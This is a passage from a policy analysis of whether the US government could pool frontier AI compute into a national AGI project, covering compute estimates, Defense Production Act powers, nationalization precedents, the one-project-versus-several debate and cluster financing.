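According to Berg and Ho, consolidating the companies' chips would by itself give a national project four or five times the compute of the largest existing one and move AI scaling forward by about a year, since frontier training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes it possible to check the multiple. It estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025:

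| Developer | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, 3.5 times OpenAI's share. With compute growing fourfold a year, OpenAI would reach that total by itself in about 11 months. The gain is slightly smaller than Berg and Ho's. A 100-day run on all five developers' compute would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

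A project could go further and take the chips that cloud companies use for other purposes. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, and 70% of them would be 11 million, or 6.4 times OpenAI's compute. That would be equivalent to about 16 months of growth. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the extra chips were already serving cloud customers, AI features in search, and the systems that choose ads and posts for Google's and Meta's users. The project would have to shut down or shrink these services, which earn much of the money that pays for new chips. The government would also need the legal means to do this, which it may not have.

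New money would add less than it would have in 2025. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) estimates that AI-related investment was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, so private companies had already matched the Apollo program's peak share of GDP. The higher figure of 1.4% also includes the kind of computing infrastructure the country was building before the boom.

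*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, though some of that is for projects abroad or unrelated to AI. Another $244 billion a year from the government would add only about a third to that total. If chip prices stayed the same, the country's stock of compute would eventually be at most about a third larger, a gain equal to three months of growth at the 2025 rate.

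The government could instead spend the money on its own project and leave the companies alone. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32 billion per million H100-equivalents, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would buy 7.6 million in the first year. OpenAI's compute was on course to quadruple in 2026, to around 7 million H100-equivalents. Without consolidation, the government would therefore have about as much compute as the leading company, and that company would have more by the time the government had built its clusters.

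Consolidation is also a one-time gain. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the industry does by taking a larger share of the world's chips. A project that already had nearly all American compute could grow only as fast as factories made new chips. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers run out of compute to take over, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year.

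The gain could also shrink before any project starts. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, their combined share grows from 20% to about 80% within five years if they keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's total triples. If the two were then the same size, merging them would only double the compute each had, which either could do alone in about six months at that growth rate.

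### What would reduce the total

These calculations all assume that the project can buy chips at normal prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out the effect of extra demand, and the market has tightened since they wrote. Hourly GPU prices rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) described high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to receive data quickly enough, as a binding constraint as models grow. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it. Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

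When suppliers cannot produce more, a large new buyer mostly pushes up prices or takes chips from other buyers. Nvidia already keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue as gross profit, and some of the government's money could just increase that profit. Supply would eventually grow, but new chip and memory factories take years to build.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also leaves little compute or time for anything else. Developers scale up in stages, with test runs before each large run, and Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than expected. A project that tried to increase training compute several hundredfold by the end of 2027 would have to skip stages or accept a high risk of failure. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs.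 More chips allow more experiments at once but do not help much when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

The schedule was tight even without such delays. The project would still have to install the chips it bought at the end of 2027 and then train for 100 days, so a run using three full years of purchases would finish in 2028 at the earliest. The government had not begun by December 2026.

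Developers also need a growing share of their chips to run finished models. Aschenbrenner noted that only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training clusters, and he expected inference to take a strong majority of all GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025 and half for research and development, which had taken the larger share the year before. If the other four developers split their compute the same way, a project that kept all five developers' services running would have about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. A 100-day training run on all of them would use 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

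Continuing to serve the companies' customers would halve the largest training run the project could do. It would not change the lead that consolidation gives the project over any one company, since each company also has customers to serve. To use all the compute for training, the government would have to cut off OpenAI's roughly one billion users and every other company's users.

A war over Taiwan could lower the estimate the most. Berg and Ho point out that such a war might prompt a national project and also stop Nvidia, which depends on TSMC, from supplying it. In that case $244 billion a year would buy few new chips. The project could still consolidate the chips already installed, but after that its compute would grow very slowly until factories elsewhere replaced the lost production.

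## Bringing private compute under one project

To pool American compute, the government would need the companies that own the chips as well as the labs that train the models. If the government merged only OpenAI and Anthropic, it would gain their researchers, model weights and leases, but cloud companies with many other customers would still own the chips.

The main legal forms run from loose to tight:

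| Form | What the government gains | What the companies keep | Law or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts | Computing time and models it pays for | Chips, weights, staff and other customers | Ordinary defense procurement |
| DX priority rating | First place in the queue for new equipment | Ownership, and payment for each order | Title I of the Defense Production Act |
| Other powers under the Act | Control over scarce goods, and a way for rivals to coordinate | Ownership | Covid vaccines, minerals, refineries |
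| Joint venture | One pool of chips and staff, with a say in running it | Shares in the venture and civilian profits | United Launch Alliance, Intelsat |
| Nationalization | The chips and the weights | Compensation | Railroads in 1917, nuclear material in 1946 |

### Contracts and priority ratings

A company can decline a government contract, or accept it and sell the rest of its capacity to someone else. The commission wanted contracts to run for several years. This matters for clusters because Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, and few companies would build a $30 billion site for a customer that might be unable to pay the following year.

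Cooperation can be looser still. The Associated Press (2025) reported that President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and directed the government to combine efforts with technology companies and universities. The next month, officials met with 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, according to Long's *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (2025).

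The Pentagon and other agencies can attach one of two ratings, DO or DX, to an order. The supplier must fill rated orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before DO orders. A DX rating is also stronger because a supplier generally cannot refuse it. The Pentagon has reserved DX for a small number of top programs, such as nuclear missiles.

A DX rating could move the government's orders for a national AGI project ahead of Amazon's or Meta's at Nvidia. The rating would affect who gets new chips first, but it would not increase the supply or reallocate the millions of chips already installed. US law also cannot compel the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make most of the advanced chips and memory. If every American lab's orders carried the rating, as the commission's request would allow, the labs would move ahead of other buyers, but none would gain priority over another.

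### The Defense Production Act

The DX rating rests on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government could not otherwise obtain it without serious disruption to the civilian market. A president could probably make that finding for AI chips, since GPU rental prices are rising and memory is in short supply.

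The word "services" may matter more than "materials", because a rated order for computing time could, in principle, oblige a cloud company to run the government's training job before its customers' work. That would be the closest thing in current law to commandeering a cluster, though a court might reject an order that took up most of a company's capacity.

The government can no longer use the Act to take the cluster itself. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that the original law included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953.

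Title III of the Defense Production Act provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, but the sums are small next to the cost of AI clusters. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries, less than half a percent of the cost of Colossus 2. Even the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested under the Act for fiscal 2027, mostly for other purposes, would not pay for one cluster of that size.

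Title VII is less well known but would help most with pooling. It allows companies to make voluntary agreements that might otherwise violate antitrust law, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use such an agreement to plan which of them would supply each part of a project, but only if they chose to join.

Most of the Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date from September 30. The president signed the stopgap in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported on November 30 that Congress still had no agreement on the next stopgap.

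Agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The voluntary agreements would survive, because the section covering them is exempt from the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service. A project could therefore lose its priority access to chips but keep its permission to coordinate.

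A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and restrict Title I to emergencies. The restriction would constrain a determined president less than it appears to, because a national emergency that the president declares would qualify.

### A joint venture on the defense-contractor model

Aschenbrenner proposes a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, which would tie the companies to the government more closely than a contract but less closely than state ownership. He compares it to Boeing and Lockheed Martin, which have private shareholders and civilian customers but build weapons to the government's specifications, using staff who hold security clearances, and need its permission to sell those weapons abroad.

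The comparison supports government control better than it supports a merger, because Boeing and Lockheed compete for many contracts and the Pentagon generally wants them to. A closer precedent for a merger is United Launch Alliance, which combined the two companies' rocket businesses in 2006 with the Pentagon's backing and conditional antitrust approval. It dominated large military launches until 2015, when SpaceX qualified to compete and offered much lower prices. Rivals can evidently merge a business when the government wants them to, but in this case the government later benefited from having a competitor outside the merger.

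Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, has discussed Intelsat as another model for an international project. Countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites as shared commercial infrastructure, and the United States took part through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. A project modeled on Intelsat would sell access to its AI, whereas a weapons program would keep its AI for the state.

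Some labs would have more reason than others to join voluntarily. By Epoch AI's figures, pooling the compute of the five leading developers would give SpaceXAI ten times what it had alone and OpenAI 3.5 times. The lab with the most compute would gain the least, and it would also have the most to give away in weights and methods. In return for joining, the government could offer labs security, permits and priority for chips, or it could threaten to withhold them. Cloud companies might need more persuading, because chips in the project could no longer serve their customers.

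### Nationalization

Outright nationalization would give the government the chips and weights without the owners' consent, but it would almost certainly need a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. President Wilson had that authority when he took over the railroads in 1917. The owners kept their property and received payment until they regained control in 1920. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by barring private ownership of the material for nuclear bombs, though there was no private bomb industry to buy out.

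The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a fund holding half of the largest AI companies. If that half is worth $7 trillion, buying the companies outright would cost roughly $14 trillion, nearly half of what the US economy produces in a year. A project would not need every company the bill covers, but taking over the ones it did need would still be by far the most expensive takeover in American history.

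Money would not secure the staff either, because they could resign. But jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the labs increasingly resemble heavy industry, with land, buildings, gas turbines and grid capacity. Governments have long experience of directing that kind of property, and a cluster would remain in place if staff left for another employer.

The 2024 paper *Soft Nationalization* calls the idea of a new Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive". It expects the government to tighten its control of the labs gradually as its security concerns grow. In a reply to a reader, one of its authors added that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. A government can set rules for each lab to help keep weights out of foreign hands and to screen models before release, but it can't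 pool chips for one training run that way.

### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful treatment of whether pooling would be wise. It tentatively concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because centralization would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

The first argument for a single project is speed. Berg and Ho estimate that it would have four or five times the leading developer's compute. Forethought accepts that this could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for the kind of safety pause Aschenbrenner describes. But China might respond by centralizing too, or blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a pause politically harder, even if it had time for one.

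The merger would also take time. Pooling would be worth about 11 months of growth to OpenAI, so if negotiating the merger, moving staff and rebuilding software delayed the work by longer than that, the project would be behind where OpenAI would have been on its own. Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips also need different software, and a single training run across all of them would be very difficult, so the usable pool would be smaller than the total.

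Supporters of a merger also want a single security perimeter, because one project has fewer security systems that can fail and can call on the government's best protection. Forethought replies that exposure also depends on the number of people and buildings, so a project as large as all the labs together could be just as exposed. It would also be a more attractive target, and a thief who got in would find the country's best model weights and methods in one place. The security argument for merging is strong only if the necessary measures are so expensive, or need such scarce experts, that the government cannot protect several labs to the same standard.

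One project would also end the race between American companies, but Forethought thinks regulation could partly achieve this without a merger. Competition also benefits safety, since rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

Another argument for one project, which regulation addresses less well, is that each separate attempt to build AGI is another chance for someone to build a system that people cannot control. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This calculation overstates the difference, because labs that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and one project with all the chips might train more dangerous systems than any of the five. Still, people who think each attempt is very risky tend to favor fewer attempts for this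 reason. Some also expect a merged project to be slower and welcome that, but for Aschenbrenner, who wants to preserve a lead over China, a slowdown would defeat much of the project's purpose.

Forethought weighs these arguments against the risk of concentrating power. If there were only one project, almost nobody outside it would have the expertise to notice if it misused its models or secretly trained them to serve a particular person, as outsiders can when there are several labs. Competing labs also have to sell their best models to keep up, which spreads the capability, whereas a single project could keep them for itself and the government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, in the extreme case, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself fast enough.

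A charter could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could limit its right to lobby or own media. Forethought doubts that such safeguards would hold. A company that stops selling its models loses to its competitors, but a project without competitors would face no such loss if it broke the charter's rule, and it might by then be powerful enough to have the rule changed.

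The disagreement is largely about which danger is greater. The Forethought paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and says that a higher figure could change its conclusion. Someone who thinks loss of control is the most likely outcome of a race could accept much more concentrated power to prevent it, but would also have to believe that a single project would be more cautious. That is doubtful if the government set up the project to win a race.

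Some designs fall between a single national project and fully independent labs. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the best with companies that would refine and sell them. This would still require pooling most of the country's chips. Two other designs would not require a pool. Several labs could continue under a central body that approved each training run much larger than previous ones, or the leading lab could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute.

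Forethought also rejects the claim that rising costs will force a merger anyway. It argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both still make money. The evidence so far is consistent with this argument, since training costs rose steeply after 2024 but at least five American developers were still competing at the end of 2025.

### Government stakes, disputes and bills since 2025

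The US government has become a shareholder in technology companies without merging them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, $2 billion across nine quantum computing companies and $874 million across seven semiconductor companies. None of these companies trains frontier models or owns a large share of AI compute. The government also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it special rights over major decisions. A golden share in a cloud company would cost the government almost nothing and could let it block the sale of a cluster or its move abroad, but it would not make the chips available to a government project.

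President Trump reportedly discussed stakes in AI companies with the industry, though nobody had published details by July 2026. Senator Sanders went much further with a bill to transfer half the equity of AI companies to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue and require them to split their AI business from the rest, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Google and Amazon would then have to decide which data centers belonged to which business, as they would before entering a joint venture.

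A government with half the votes in every leading lab could push them to merge, but that is not the bill's purpose. The fund would pay the public a 5% annual dividend, and a merger that cut off paying customers would reduce it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both government stakes and outright ownership, arguing that they rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

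The idea of a voluntary merger faced a harder test in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its AI. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had ethical concerns about unchecked government use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and reportedly suggested it would let him force Anthropic to hand over its technology on the government's terms. Such a use would have gone far beyond the Act's earlier application to AI in 2024, when the Biden administration used it to make developers report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

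By early March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, making it the first American AI company to receive that designation, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026). The label discourages defense contractors from using a company's products, so it pushed a leading lab away from the government, while a national project would need to bring it in. The dispute concerned only the terms on which the military could use finished models. Agreeing to pool several labs' chips, weights and staff would be much harder. But supporters of a government project could take the episode as evidence that the government will not let a company decide how it uses a vital technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the confrontation brought the question of private control to public attention.

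Since then the White House has mostly preferred agreements. In June President Trump asked companies to give the government early access to their models, and cut the voluntary review period from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). In September the administration announced an accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as an alternative to regulation (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not published. This gradual tightening is close to what *Soft Nationalization* predicted, but it applies to the release of models and leaves the chips with the companies.

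The bill that would give the government the most power over compute has the opposite aim to a national AGI project. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want it to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

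Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that labs would have to give the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The department would also decide which AI systems count as advanced and need a permit. A later government that wanted to race to build AGI would need a new law to lift the ban, but it would already have officials who knew where the labs' clusters were and what ran on them.

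## Paying for the clusters: public appropriations or private capital

A government that brought the companies' chips under one project would still have to pay for the next clusters. With private capital, companies use the revenue from each generation of models to justify a larger cluster, and rely on debt and outside investors until that revenue arrives. With public appropriations, Congress provides the money and taxpayers bear the risk. Aschenbrenner expects private funding to give way to public funding.

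### Private money first, then Congress

For the private route, he starts from press reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. He estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million, which the billions Microsoft and OpenAI were earning from AI would have covered. He expected each tenfold increase in investment to produce models that earned enough to justify the next. Companies must order a cluster years before it earns anything, so investment runs ahead of revenue even when everything goes well.

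He then extended OpenAI's six-month doubling to the large technology companies. If one of them had $10 billion of annual AI revenue in early 2025, it would have $100 billion by mid-2026. (A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, so at that rate the company would reach $100 billion in the autumn.) To show that $100 billion was conceivable, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on, which comes to $140 billion a year. After that, he thought, companies would each invest hundreds of billions of dollars and sell bonds on a similar scale.

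Aschenbrenner expects public funding to begin with the government project. Once officials see that AGI is close, he writes, "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power". He wants Congress involved because the investment would be so large and because the project would need checks and balances. He does not say what share of the funding would be public, or whether taxpayers would own what they paid for.

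He also thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing $100 billion or less will be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster would be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turned out to be harder than he expected. By his figures, private capital could probably pay for AGI, and Congress would mostly be paying for what came afterward. His case for starting a government project earlier must therefore rest on security and command rather than funding.

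### The forecast and actual spending

Aschenbrenner assumed that worldwide AI investment would roughly double every year. The last column below shows what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on all their capital projects, based on figures Fitzgerald compiled.

| Year | Forecast AI investment, worldwide | AI chips as a share of TSMC's advanced output | Four companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
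| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10% | about $250 billion |
| 2026 | $500 billion | about 25% | $720–740 billion (expected) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | about 100% | |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 4 times capacity in 2024 | |

The two dollar columns measure different things. The companies' figures leave out every other investor in AI but include spending that has little to do with AI. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending.

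Spending has run ahead of the forecast. The four companies spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of more than $450 billion, whereas yearly doubling would have put worldwide spending at $300 billion. In the same quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put their expected total for 2026 at nearly three times the 2024 level.

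Epoch AI estimated that spending in 2026 was running at a rate of almost $1 trillion a year. It would have to double in two years to reach Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028, which is slower than it has grown recently. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2030 is much less plausible, because investment would have to quadruple between 2028 and 2030, and chipmakers would need four times the advanced capacity that TSMC had in 2024. Aschenbrenner estimated that the factories for chips, memory and packaging alone could cost more than $1 trillion.

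### How the companies are paying

Until recently the four largest companies could pay for their clusters out of profits, but that is becoming difficult. According to Fitzgerald, their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

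Raising capital spending from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 would cost another $270 billion. If the companies spent all their remaining free cash flow, they would still need roughly $200 billion, either from growth in their businesses or from lenders and investors.

Much of the money so far has come from advertising, office software and ordinary cloud services, so the AI boom has not fully tested Aschenbrenner's idea that each generation of models can pay for the next. Chittum (2026) described demand as hot in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But Meta told investors that its AI, Muse, takes a great deal of compute to run and would become profitable only after it became much more efficient and its revenue grew. Meta expects Muse's cost efficiency to improve more than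 tenfold within a year.

The companies have also promised money they have not yet spent. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started. The total is more than five times its expected capital spending for 2026, but it covers energy and inventory as well as computing equipment, and it falls due over several years.

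Outside investors pay for some sites directly. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the finished buildings under leases that start in 2028 and 2029. Its partners must provide the other $33 billion. They depend on Meta's rent, so their main risk is that Meta stops paying or leaves when a lease ends.

Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, takes this approach further, with a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of how the essay's predictions had turned out, lists the partners as SoftBank, a Japanese investor; Oracle, a cloud company; and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The plan averages $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what the four large companies expected to spend in 2026. The full $500 billion would pay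 for 15 or 16 campuses at the cost of the Abilene site.

OpenAI has no large advertising business to pay for its clusters, so more companies share the risk. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the site with bank loans and money from Blue Owl, an investment firm. Oracle leases the site and sells the computing power to OpenAI. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, Oracle would still owe rent, and Crusoe's lenders would depend on Oracle's ability to pay it.

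*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls Stargate a public-private partnership for national security "under commercial wrapping". That description fits how politicians have promoted Stargate but not how its backers pay for it. Its lenders need customers to pay every month, which makes it very different from a weapons program.

### Railways, telecoms and war loans

Aschenbrenner knew that his totals would sound far-fetched, and he used historical cases to defend the figure of $1 trillion a year, which he put at about 3% of US GDP.

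- Private investors in British railways spent a total of about 40% of GDP between 1841 and 1850. The same share of the US economy would be about $11 trillion over ten years.
- Telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.
- The United States borrowed more than 60% of GDP during the Second World War, equivalent to over $17 trillion. Britain and Japan each borrowed more than 100%.

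The railways are his best evidence that private investors will put several percent of a country's income into one technology each year without a government running the program. The telecom boom was smaller than it sounds, since four companies expected their spending in 2026 alone to reach almost three-quarters of the boom's total.

Many investors lost money in both cases. British railway shares lost more than half their value after 1845, and the telecom boom ended in bankruptcies, including WorldCom's in 2002. But the countries still had the tracks and cables, which other companies bought cheaply and used for decades.

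A long AI bust would wipe out much of the value of the investment in clusters. Google spends about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% goes to data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If demand took six years to recover, a later owner would inherit useful buildings and power connections but mostly obsolete chips. A government that stockpiled compute for a future emergency would have the same problem.

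The war loans show that a state can raise far more than the companies can. But those governments were already at war, and they borrowed for soldiers, ships and food as well as new weapons. The comparison supports the idea that Congress could raise trillions of dollars after a great shock, but it provides little evidence about whether Congress would do so in peacetime because of a forecast.

Aschenbrenner also points out that China has spent more than 40% of its GDP on investment for two decades. That figure covers housing, roads, factories and everything else the country built, so it is a poor guide to what any country would spend on a single technology.

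None of these cases reaches the $8 trillion he forecast for 2030, about a quarter of US GDP. He suggests such spending could become plausible if AGI greatly increased economic growth. But AI would already be paying for itself by then, so the forecast gives no reason to expect the money beforehand.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The Genesis Mission is the largest US public funding program for AI-driven science, and officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. Most of the $5 billion in federal commitments is for things other than the first 278 projects, though news reports in July 2026, including Stan's, conflated the two.

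The 278 projects came from a $293 million funding call, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026). That is about $1 million per project. The largest will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The department said selection did not commit it to provide any money, because it still had to negotiate each award.

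More than 15 agencies account for the rest. Smith (2026) reported in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* that the Pentagon was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. The National Science Foundation put $380 million into 20 laboratories that AI systems can run with little human help, and smaller sums into data. Through the program, the Pentagon and the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads also want to use AI to design weapons faster.

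In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One team will build a detailed simulation of a fusion machine. Others will expand a database of RNA structures, map underground heat for geothermal power, and design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Researchers on Genesis projects also get access to advanced models and the national laboratories' supercomputers.

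Eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion the same day in AI tools and computing credits, which researchers can spend on the companies' services. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Microsoft had already promised $60 million in July, which Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, called a drop in the bucket. It equals about three hours of Microsoft's capital spending in 2026.

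The whole program is small next to a frontier cluster. Colossus 2 costs $32 billion per million H100-equivalents. At that rate, $5 billion would buy about 156,000 H100-equivalents and $2.4 billion another 75,000. Even if every dollar went to chips and buildings, the total would be less than a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend $5 billion in a little over two days.

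The Genesis Mission differs from the 2024 proposals in more than size. It gives hundreds of separate teams money to use AI on scientific problems, not to build a more capable AI. The companies lend computing time to the government and keep their clusters, weights and customers. A later government could build on the contracts and the shared computing platform, but it would first have to change the program's purpose.

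When the Department of Energy announces awards for "super intelligence", it means AI in general. President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

### Guarantees, tax credits, stakes and advance orders

Between private capital and a full appropriation, the government has several ways to make a cluster cheaper or safer for its investors.

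With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. Congress needs to appropriate only the expected loss. If officials expected to lose 5% on $60 billion of loans, Congress would need to appropriate $3 billion up front. Guarantees are therefore attractive to a government short of money, but they also make it easy to take on a large risk without noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop for the company's chip financing. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers.

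Tax credits pay part of the cost whether or not a project succeeds. The United States gives companies a credit worth 35% of the cost of a chip factory, in addition to the $39 billion for manufacturing and $11 billion for research provided by the CHIPS Act of 2022. Clusters do not qualify for the credit, though OpenAI has asked the government to extend it to AI data centers. Companies can already deduct the full price of servers from their taxable profits in the first year. At a 21% tax rate, deducting $65 billion of servers this way brings forward $13.65 billion of tax savings that would otherwise arrive over several years, much like an interest-free loan.

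The government can also buy shares, as it did in Intel, largely by converting grants it had already promised. Or it can order computing time in advance, which gives the builder a guaranteed customer. It took the same approach with Covid vaccines, buying doses before anyone knew which would work. But its AI contracts are far too small to support a cluster. The $200 million contract that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic was worth less than 1% of the cost of Colossus 2.

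The choice between these forms matters most when a cluster loses money. If one costs $100 billion and earns only $50 billion over its life after electricity and other running costs, someone must lose $50 billion, ignoring interest. In the table, owners put in $40 billion and lenders $60 billion unless the first column gives a different arrangement.

| How the cluster is financed | Owners lose | Lenders lose | Taxpayers lose |
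|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays in cash | $50 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Owners and lenders | $40 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| The same, with a full loan guarantee | $40 billion | 0 | $10 billion |
| Full guarantee, and owners borrow $80 billion | $20 billion | 0 | $30 billion |
| 35% tax credit; owners and lenders split the rest 40:60 | $15 billion | 0 | $35 billion |
| Government buys half the shares | $20 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
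| Government orders half the computing at full cost | $25 billion | 0 | $25 billion |
| Congress pays for everything | 0 | 0 | $50 billion |

Owners lose first because they receive only what is left after lenders are repaid. In the second row, lenders receive all of the cluster's $50 billion and are still short $10 billion. A guarantee moves that shortfall to taxpayers. It also removes the lenders' reason to insist that owners risk much of their own money, so the guarantee in the third row is likely to lead to the smaller owner stake in the fourth. Taxpayers then lose three times as much on the same cluster.

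With an advance order, the government pays $50 billion for half the cluster's computing, which the market values at $25 billion, and the owners sell the other half for $25 billion. Taxpayers at least get the use of half the cluster. Shares are the only mixed form that would give taxpayers a direct part of the profit if the cluster did well.

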